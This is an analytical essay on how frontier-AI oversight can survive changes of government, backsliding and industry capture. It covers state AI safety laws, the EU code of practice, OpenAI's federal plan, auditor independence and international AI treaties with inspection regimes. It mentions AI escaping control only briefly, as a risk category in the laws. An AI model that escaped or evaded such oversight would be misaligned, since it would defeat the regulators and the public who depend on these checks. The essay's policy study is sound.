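A government that controls the testers can suppress a bad result, and a developer that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Public disclosure avoids both problems, but developers write the disclosures themselves.

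### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The laws count only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes control.

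The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and normally send it a summary every three months of any risks from models they use internally. The public cannot request these reports and will see only anonymised totals each year. The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions of the bill, shows that legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030.

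The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law. The act still has some useful differences from California's. Large developers fund the office that administers it, which gives the office some protection against hostile budget cuts. The office must also send its yearly report to the minority leaders of both chambers, so the governing party cannot keep the report to itself.

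Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits begin in 2028, a year later than first planned. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as time to build up auditing expertise. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

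Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and the state receives the same redacted version.

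Under the three-way test, all three laws make the state attorney general the enforcer, and none lets private citizens sue over violations of the safety duties. None provides for an attorney general who never brings a case. Voters in each of these states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor cannot end enforcement by dismissing one official. But an attorney general who disagrees with the law can decline to enforce it. The Illinois law also has no provision for a developer that cannot find a competent auditor.

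### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice lets the regulator see much more. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could start enforcing the underlying duties.

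Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a developer gives the AI Office a full report on each model by the time it reaches the market. It has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The regulator therefore sees nearly everything, while the public may see very little. In Illinois, both read the same redacted audit.

Developers who sign the code must also have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless it is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. They are also exempt if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. *European Union Publishes Its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that there had been talk of removing the requirement altogether.

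The code therefore has provisions for a missing evaluator but none for a weak AI Office. The independent experts who led the drafting raised that problem in a separate statement, calling for 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. The code also allows a developer to withhold information from the AI Office when its own country's national security laws require it to. The leading signatories are American, and the US government, which cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, might also forbid a developer to show the AI Office a full report.

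### OpenAI's federal framework

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would combine all three kinds of check in one federal law. Once the American testing centre had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before release. Private firms would audit large developers every year, and developers would publish their safety frameworks. The centre could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), written on OpenAI's behalf, praised the three state laws as steps towards a common baseline.

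In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of the plan, Khan (2026) objects mainly to the order of the plan's steps. Congress could displace state law in a day, but the tests, definitions and qualified auditors meant to replace it would take years to create. The plan never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Khan also questions the need for a new private auditing industry. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments, perhaps sooner and more independently.

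The deadline is the part of the plan most exposed to politics. The plan names the centre, but whenever the centre misses a deadline, the developer may release its model. A president who wanted no testing could therefore leave the centre too short of staff to meet its deadlines, and every model could be released lawfully without any repeal. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should instead trigger a short extension, so that understaffing the centre would delay developers, as it would under a true licence.

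As Khan acknowledges, OpenAI's choice has the advantage that no government official would act as a censor between a company and the public. But a misleading evaluation could still damage a company, and the centre's director would report to the commerce secretary, who signed the June letter against Anthropic, or to another senior cabinet official. The plan does not address that danger or what would protect the director from dismissal.

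### What gives a finding consequences

An honest audit finding changes a developer's behaviour only if it may have unpleasant consequences. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeated ones. For the smallest company covered, with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For a company a hundred times larger it is 0.002%, which is too little to be much of a deterrent. Raising the cap would strengthen the rule, but it would also increase the harm a vindictive attorney general could do with the law and the temptation to misuse it.

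Someone also has to decide who counts as an auditor. Illinois asks for "demonstrated competence" without appointing an official to judge it, which leaves the choice largely to the developer. OpenAI would have the testing centre certify auditors, which would let a captured centre exclude the strict ones. The same problem has arisen in finance. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, arguing that it duplicated the securities regulator's work. The provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds, but in July the regulator's new chair asked the board's head to resign, and she did.

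Whistleblowers matter because an auditor sees only what a company shows. California and Illinois protect staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to fix it. California also puts a heavy burden of proof on a company accused of retaliation and lets the employee ask a court for an immediate order. But these protections do not cover employees who go to the press, and New York's Act has no whistleblower section at all. If the authority they report to has been captured, employees may therefore have no other protected way to raise the problem. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act within a set period, or who have good reason to think an authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

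Liability depends on working courts but not on the cooperation of officials. Accident victims could use a developer's published framework as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit, since the state laws preserve existing remedies. OpenAI opposes any blanket exemption from liability, but as Khan points out, it does not say what standard of care a developer must meet. Compensation also comes too late for the worst accidents.

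### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The best evidence on auditors whom companies hire themselves comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). About half of the 473 plants kept choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent technicians to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

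Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

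The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Its effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Still, the result is a serious warning for Illinois. A ban on fees that depend on an audit's result does not remove the auditor's hope of being hired again next year, and with so few frontier developers, losing one client would be a serious loss. The closest remedy would be for the state to assign auditors at random and collect their fees from developers. New York already collects fees from developers to fund its AI office.

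Repeat measurements would be harder to arrange for AI. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney, but experts do not yet agree on how to measure loss of control. Khan therefore thinks the industry's most lasting influence comes from writing the tests. If developers had shaped the benchmarks, a neutral law would enforce the industry's preferences.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, 13 advocacy such as lobbying, 10 influence over academic research, and nine information management. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, missing rules or rules with the wrong priorities. The interviews show which channels informed people worry about, but not how often those channels changed a law. Companies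 would also be able to use several of these channels to influence a body that writes AI tests, because its staff would depend on the companies for data, models and future jobs.

### Oversight bodies under pressure

One evening in January 2025, President Trump dismissed inspectors general across the American government by emails that cited changing priorities. He told reporters that such dismissals were common and that some of the inspectors had been unfair or had not done their jobs. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. Apparently, a notice rule can slow a dismissal only if someone enforces it before the dismissal happens.

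The following month the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports the inspectors, saying they had become corrupt and partisan. Oversight.gov, the website that collects their reports, went offline until the office released some of the funds, after two senior Republican senators had objected.

On 1 August 2025 Trump also dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the American jobs figures. That morning's report had shown weak hiring in July and cut the totals for May and June by 258,000. Trump claimed, without evidence, that she had rigged the numbers to make him look bad, while his advisers pointed to the size of the revisions. The next report was also weak, showing 22,000 new jobs in August and revising June's gain to a loss. Career staff compile the figures by a fixed method on a published calendar, and the commissioner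 does not see them until they are finished. The AI testing centre had no such calendar, so officials could halt its reports with an instruction.

Hungary's State Audit Office shows how an audit can be used against a political opponent. László Domokos, a former member of parliament for the governing party, Fidesz, began a twelve-year term as its head in 2010. In December 2017, four months before a national election, the office found that Jobbik, then the strongest opposition party, had rented billboards below the market price, which the law treats as an illegal donation. The fine and a matching cut in state funding came to about 660 million forints, or €2 million. Jobbik could not appeal against the finding in court. The party may well have paid less than the market price, but critics objected that the office took no comparable action over the government's own billboard campaigns, which closely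 matched Fidesz's message.

An AI audit regime could fail in the same way if a regulator examined one developer's paperwork closely and ignored another's, even if every finding against the first were true. A right of appeal would help, as would the duty to publish comparable cases suggested above for licensing.

### Whether disclosure outlasts enforcement

Supporters of disclosure argue that it lasts longer than enforcement because published facts remain known even if a government stops imposing penalties. Some American experience supports them. In early 2025 federal agencies took down thousands of web pages and datasets, partly to comply with the president's orders on gender and diversity. Archivists had already copied much of the material, and a judge ordered health agencies to restore some of their pages.

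The claim is true of what a developer has already published, but not of its next report. Once a state stops enforcing the duty to disclose, a developer can publish less or stop altogether. Reports also go out of date quickly, since a safety report on a 2025 model is of little use for judging what its successor can do in 2027. Disclosure would therefore leave good evidence for a later investigation, but would soon stop providing warnings of danger.

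The usual objection to audits and disclosure is that they change little without a free press or courts. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan tested part of this in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), using Brazilian audits of towns chosen by lottery. Mayors whose audits revealed corruption before the 2004 election did worse at the polls, and the effect was stronger in towns with a local radio station. The audits were the same everywhere, so voters' response depended partly on whether local radio broadcast the findings.

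Outsiders can sometimes check claims without the government's help. In December 2021 Turkey's official statistics put yearly inflation at 36%, while ENAG, a group of academics who collected their own price data, estimated 83%. The statistics agency had filed a criminal complaint against the group, but it could not hide prices that every shopper could see. Researchers abroad can likewise test any model that the public can use, but not a model that a company uses only internally or a version without its safeguards. Under the state laws, companies send officials confidential risk summaries for internal models, so the public depends most on the government to oversee these models, which it cannot test itself.

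### Changes of government, backsliding and capture

The state laws should survive ordinary changes in federal leadership unless the federal government overrides them. The December 2025 executive order that tries to limit state regulation already threatens states' broadband funding, Government Technology reported. A new state attorney general could stop enforcing that state's law without any change to its text. Companies would probably keep publishing their frameworks for a while, because they did so voluntarily before the law required it.

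Democratic backsliding would damage government tests first, since a single order can suppress them. Private auditors are harder to silence because they work for themselves, but they often have other business with the government. In 2025 Trump issued orders against several law firms whose clients or lawyers had opposed him, accusing the firms of abusing the legal system. Four sued and won, while nine others made deals promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work. An audit firm with federal contracts might fear similar retaliation if it published a finding that embarrassed a favoured developer. Disclosure rules are harder to turn against a company than tests or audits, though officials could still fine selected firms for incomplete documents.

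After a regime change, copies of published reports would survive abroad, while the new rulers would take over the confidential ones, as they would a licensing agency's records. Europe's system is more exposed to this risk than Illinois's because the EU's AI Office holds unredacted reports.

Capture by industry is the most likely failure, and it can happen without political upheaval. The Gujarat auditors produced false reports in a working democracy with courts and a regulator. Illinois has until 2028 to change who assigns and pays its auditors. The change would be easier before the first contracts create an industry with a reason to defend the current arrangement.

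## Agreements between states

An agreement between the United States and China works only while each government chooses to comply, because nobody can fine them the way Illinois can fine a developer that refuses an audit. Scher and colleagues expect that their proposed halt to superintelligence might have to last for decades. In that case, most of the governments that have to comply would not be the ones that signed it.

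### Why a government keeps its predecessor's promise

Jamaica's promise to its telephone company was credible partly because a court in London could enforce it. States rarely give a foreign court that power over their weapons or their most valuable industries, so promises between them need something else to make them credible.

Under international law, a treaty binds the state, so it also binds every later government, including one that took power in a revolution. A state cannot excuse a breach by citing its own laws. Foreign ministries mostly follow these rules by habit, but few courts can hear a case against a state without its consent.

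Ratification is a state's formal acceptance of a treaty, usually after its legislature has approved it. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which normally requires support from both parties, so the opposition shares responsibility for the commitment. Leaving is much easier, because presidents have ended treaties without Congress's approval. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end the defence treaty with Taiwan on his own. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. Supporters of an AI treaty could ask for the same protection, though no court has ruled on it.

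National courts can also stop a government from leaving an agreement. In October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A High Court ruled the following February that the government needed parliament's approval first, and the government withdrew the notice. A court under the ruling party's control would have been unlikely to rule against the government.

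A state that breaks its promises may find it harder to make new agreements, but other states often still ally with it. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that they tend to put unreliable allies into larger alliances, which spread the risk, or sign extra alliances with others. An AI agreement without the United States would achieve little, so other governments would probably accept it as a partner even if it were unreliable, and hedge against that.

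Mutual benefit matters most, and a simple model shows why a partner's politics affect it. Suppose compliance is worth *c* a year to a government. Breaking the agreement would bring a one-off gain *g* and end the agreement for good. The government values next year's benefits at a fraction *d* of this year's. Keeping the promise pays if

*c* · *d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *g*.

With *d* = 0.95, the future benefits are worth 19 times *c*. If the partner also has a chance *q* each year of electing a government that leaves the agreement, *d* falls to *d*(1 − *q*). The future benefits are then worth 5.9 times *c* at *q* = 10% and 2.5 times *c* at *q* = 25%. Even a government with very stable politics therefore has less reason to keep a promise to an unstable partner.

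For AI, the dispute is mostly about how much a state would gain by cheating on an agreement. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence built with today's methods would endanger everyone, including its builder. A government that agrees sees nothing to gain by cheating, but one that expects to control the system may think cheating would bring it military supremacy. A single election can move a state from one belief to the other.

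### What an agreement on AI would need

An agreement to limit AI needs a way to find the relevant chips, a body that can update the limits, national laws that bind companies, and a response to cheating. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covers all of these, with definitions and commentary. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

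In the 2025 draft, an Executive Council sets policy and the budget, and a technical body under a Director-General does the daily work. The council's only members at first are the United States and China. The council needs consensus for every proactive decision, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, but the council can recall them. The Director-General can change a computing threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

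These vetoes make the draft more acceptable to two suspicious powers, but they also leave it vulnerable if either government changes its mind. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year. If a new government blocked every update for three years, a training run at the legal limit of 10^24 operations could match one that had needed 2.7 × 10^25. The draft bans research into better methods partly to prevent this, but the government blocking the updates would also be the one enforcing that ban at home.

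The council also approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. It decides by consensus, so either power could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. No member has ever requested one, so nobody knows whether a great power would let the inspectors in. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the veto in their proposal by supporting each side's own intelligence gathering, which needs nobody's approval.

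The draft agreement sets out in detail how to respond to cheating by a government, in steps that start with diplomacy and sanctions and can end with action to disrupt a forbidden project. It also names the intelligence and police agencies that would look for chips. Each state has to stop forbidden work within its borders, but the articles on purpose and structure do not mention national courts or legislatures. Those articles would not protect a scientist accused of forbidden research in a country without independent courts, and one of the two governments in charge already runs a country without them.

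Many people, including OpenAI's leaders in 2023, have proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A national authority accounts for a state's uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors check those accounts with measurements, cameras and seals in case the authority is dishonest. If a state breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

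The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom), which accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI treaty closely modelled on it would therefore leave the United States and China largely uninspected. The treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles are a better precedent, though they covered only two countries, and missiles are easier to recognise than training runs.

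### How often states break their commitments

Military alliances provide some of the best evidence on whether states keep their promises. States have honoured them in about three-quarters of cases, judged by what each treaty required. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines how changes of leadership affected alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 1989. When a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the predecessor had, autocracies became more likely to abandon an alliance early. Democracies did not, perhaps because democratic leaders need treaties that their opponents can accept.

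Evidence that democracies are reliable allies is encouraging for AI agreements that have to outlast elections, but the data end in 1989, before the recent polarization of American politics. An AI treaty would also require a state to hold back its own industry, which is different from helping an ally. And democracies may look reliable because they promise less. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) found that democracies tend to choose alliances with limited duties, such as a duty to consult.

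Studies disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies in wartime. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2004) found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that they were more likely to, and that major powers broke their commitments more often than small states. Democracies probably keep their commitments more consistently when governments change, but the evidence that they keep more of them overall is mixed. An AI agreement would depend mainly on two major powers, one of them an autocracy.

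Using a dataset of 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) find in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that states typically leave to force changes in an organisation, often face negative consequences, and often come back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO can survive such absences, but a state that left an AI agreement for two years would have time to train several generations of models.

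International organisations come to an end less often than states withdraw from them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals do not generally end an organisation, though it can end sooner if a founding member leaves. When an economically powerful state leaves, the organisation seems more likely to survive, often because the departure prompts reform or the state later returns. The United States and China would be both founders and economically powerful members under the draft treaty, so these findings conflict on how the departure of either would affect its survival.

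Scholars disagree about how much nationalism drives withdrawals from international organisations, but diverging interests and the example of other departing states both seem to matter. Counts of withdrawals omit governments that stay in an organisation but ignore its rules or withhold their dues.

Populist governments have often clashed with international courts. Erik Voeten, in *Populism and Backlashes against International Courts* (2020), argues that these courts protect people whom populists treat as a corrupt elite or as outsiders, and that populism helps leaders mobilise voters against foreign judges. In 2018 President Rodrigo Duterte announced that the Philippines would leave the International Criminal Court, weeks after the court's prosecutor began to examine killings in his war on drugs. The court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member, and in March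 2025, under a later president, the police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague.

Cases like this explain why populists attack courts, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens. South Africa's attempt to leave the International Criminal Court came from a long-established governing party. An AI body that mainly counts chips would threaten leaders less than a criminal court does, so it would probably provoke fewer such attacks.

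### Arms control after elections, revolution and collapse

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not send the deal to the Senate, where it would have failed, and the parties never signed it as a treaty. Months before the deal, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the limits. American institutions were intact throughout, and the withdrawal followed an ordinary change of president.

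Iran stayed in the NPT after its 1979 revolution but did not fully comply with it. The shah's government had ratified the treaty in 1970. The Islamic Republic rejected much of what the shah had done, but it remained a member because membership supported its claim to civilian nuclear technology. It also hid an enrichment programme, which exiles exposed in 2002, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection duties.

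The Soviet Union signed the START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991 and dissolved five months later. Russia took over its treaty obligations, but Soviet nuclear weapons were also based in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In 1992 all four countries joined START I under a new protocol, and the other three promised to give up nuclear weapons. By the end of 1996 they had sent their warheads to Russia.

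The agreement survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its two parties, because the new states wanted recognition and aid, and nobody wanted warheads to go missing. In return for giving up its nuclear weapons, Ukraine received a written assurance in 1994 that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. The assurance included no means of enforcement, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

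New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. An expiry date limits how long one government can bind its successors, but it can also end an agreement when relations are too poor to negotiate another.

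In these cases, the parties' interests explain the outcome better than the kind of political change does. But the comparison covers only a few famous agreements, and both collapse and revolution could have gone much worse.

### A data deal and its missing watchdog

Some agreements depend on institutions inside a partner country. European law restricts the export of personal data to countries without comparable protection. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down two deals that let data flow freely to the United States, because of American surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies. The third deal, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, relied on the Federal Trade Commission to police companies. It also relied on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog for American surveillance, and on a new Data Protection Review Court for Europeans'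 complaints.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the U.S. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one active member, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. That was too few for a quorum. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reports that District Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May that Congress had lawfully restricted such dismissals.

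In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, put that ruling on hold. The judges then waited for the Supreme Court's decision on the FTC (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The dismissed members have a harder case after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but the board advises and investigates without regulating anyone, which could still distinguish it from the FTC. In mid-November, when the case was still undecided, James (2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

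The deal has so far survived in the EU's courts. In September 2025 the General Court rejected a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, notes that the judges assessed American law as it stood in 2023, when the Commission approved the deal and Joe Biden was president. In earlier cases the Court of Justice considered the situation at the time of the appeal. Latombe has appealed to that court, and its choice of date could decide the case.

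The *Slaughter* ruling then removed the FTC's independence. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy group noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and called for an orderly withdrawal. The group also noted that the review court depends on an executive order, which the president can change at any time. The EU's data protection board asked the Commission in July to review the deal.

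*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials on both sides say the deal is sound. An American official argued that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that complaints go through several other stages before reaching it. A Commission official said the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the deal and does not affect other legal routes for sending data. These are fair points, but they concern the FTC's powers, while critics object that the president can now direct how the FTC uses them.

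More than 3,700 organisations use the deal, so both governments have strong reasons to keep it even with weaker safeguards. Governments could also keep an AI agreement in which each side accepts the other's safety tests, even after its safeguards weaken. If American officials pressured their testing centre, US partners would have to choose between relying on doubtful results and giving up the benefits of the agreement.

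### Whether inspectors can replace trust

Arms inspections reduce the need to trust another country's institutions. American negotiators never relied on Soviet newspapers or judges to expose hidden missiles. Inspecting AI data centres could reduce the need for trust in much the same way.

If a country declares 200 data centres and secretly runs forbidden training at four of them, inspectors who visit 40 at random have a 59% chance of reaching at least one of the four. After three such rounds, the chance is 93%. These figures hold only if the forbidden work continues between rounds, the inspectors recognise it, and the country has declared every site. Visits to declared sites cannot find undeclared ones, so Scher and colleagues want governments to track down existing chips as well as count new ones. They also want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first, since chips that could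 report on their own use are not ready.

Inspections depend on the host's consent. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT weeks later and tested a bomb in 2006. The expulsion gave other governments a clear warning and nearly four years to act. With AI, governments might have far less time, because a country that already owns the chips could start training at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they judge that too costly.

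Verification also cannot make a government stay in an agreement it no longer wants. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal even though the inspections were working.

Inspectors can count chips but cannot easily judge whether a safety test was conducted honestly, whether a regulator treated two companies alike, or whether a government used its list of AI researchers to watch dissidents. To find out, outsiders depend on courts, journalists and officials inside the country. An agreement that limits the size of training runs therefore depends less on its partners' institutions than one that requires each government to regulate its companies well. Most agreements that governments have signed are of the second kind.

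### AI agreements in late 2026

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first published list of signatories had six governments and remained open to others, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a Turkish news report. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, including Japan and the United Kingdom. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, but the United States and China did not.

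The signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a shared public store of test results. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks teeth. The call has no deadlines, inspections or penalties, so a signatory can stop complying without withdrawing.

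The call names the "competent national authorities" that would set and oversee safety standards, but it does not provide for cases where a government has weakened them, and it does not mention approval by legislatures. The call will soon lose its main sponsor, because France elects a new president in the spring of 2027 and Macron cannot stand again.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact has one advantage over the Paris Call, because the United States and China both belong to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. But the G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff or legal powers, and another country will chair it in 2028. Because Trump opposes global AI rules, a text that every member accepts would probably have to be very general.

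On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will inherit the deadline. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but any enforcement through the Security Council would be subject to the same vetoes that limit the nuclear system.

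### How each disruption would affect an AI agreement

The main danger to agreements like these is an ordinary change of government, because leaders made them without legislative approval and can leave them without it. The United States, for example, joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A treaty approved by the Senate would be more durable, particularly if Congress also wrote its main duties into domestic law. Few international limits on AI could win two-thirds of the Senate today. A modest agreement on reporting incidents might, and the state laws already require developers to make similar reports.

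Democratic backsliding can leave an agreement in force while removing the institutions it relies on, as the data deal shows. Negotiators could list those institutions in the agreement and have it suspended automatically if one of them loses its quorum or legal independence. This would make sense for data transfers, because suspension protects Europeans' data, but it could backfire for limits on dangerous AI, because suspension would free the offending government from its obligations. It would be better for a treaty on those limits to require more inspections as soon as a national regulator loses its independence. A backsliding government could also misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

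Regime change threatens agreements less than it seems to, since new rulers often want recognition and inherit their predecessors' interests. The transition itself is the greater risk. Moving warheads out of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus took years, which left time to negotiate, whereas someone could copy a model's weights out of a collapsing state in hours.

Companies could quietly capture the technical bodies that write the standards. This risk applies to the Paris Call, under which companies would help create the framework for evaluating their own models. A single government can also capture an international body if it pays much of the budget or holds a veto. Under the draft treaty, two governments would each hold a veto and pay much of the budget, so a company would need to persuade only one of them to block a tighter limit.

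## Dividing authority among several bodies

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China a veto each, so that neither has to trust the other. Many writers want a similar arrangement within countries, with several bodies sharing power over AI in case one government neglects or abuses it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose dividing authority over AI as federalism and the separation of powers divide government authority. They acknowledge that such mechanisms presuppose "a governance structure capable of distributing power", so by the three-way test they name their main assumption. Dividing authority can't protect a country that has already lost its courts and elections, but it may limit the damage from one bad election.

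### Two ways to divide a power

Redundancy means several bodies have the same power and each can use it alone, while a shared veto means they have to agree before any of them uses it.

Suppose three bodies can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Each has a 20% chance of being captured by people who would ignore real dangers and use the power against their opponents. If these risks are independent, the probability that all three are captured is 0.2³ = 0.008, and the probability that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

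Suppose each of three bodies has an independent 20% chance of being captured. If any one of them can enforce the rule alone, there is a 0.8% chance that all three are captured and nobody can enforce it, but a 48.8% chance that at least one is captured and can abuse its power. If all three must agree, the chance of abuse falls to 0.8%, but the chance that a captured body can block every legitimate order is 48.8%. If two of the three must agree, each failure has a 10.4% chance.

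The choice depends on which failure would do more harm. If *L* is the harm when nobody can enforce the rule and *H* is the harm when somebody abuses it, the expected harm is 0.008*L* + 0.488*H* under redundancy and 0.488*L* + 0.008*H* under a shared veto. Redundancy is therefore better when *L* is larger than *H*. The two-of-three rule has a lower expected harm than either unless one harm is more than four times the other. A duty to publish safety tests suits several independent enforcers because misusing it does limited damage, but a switch that can disable a company's chips needs wide agreement.

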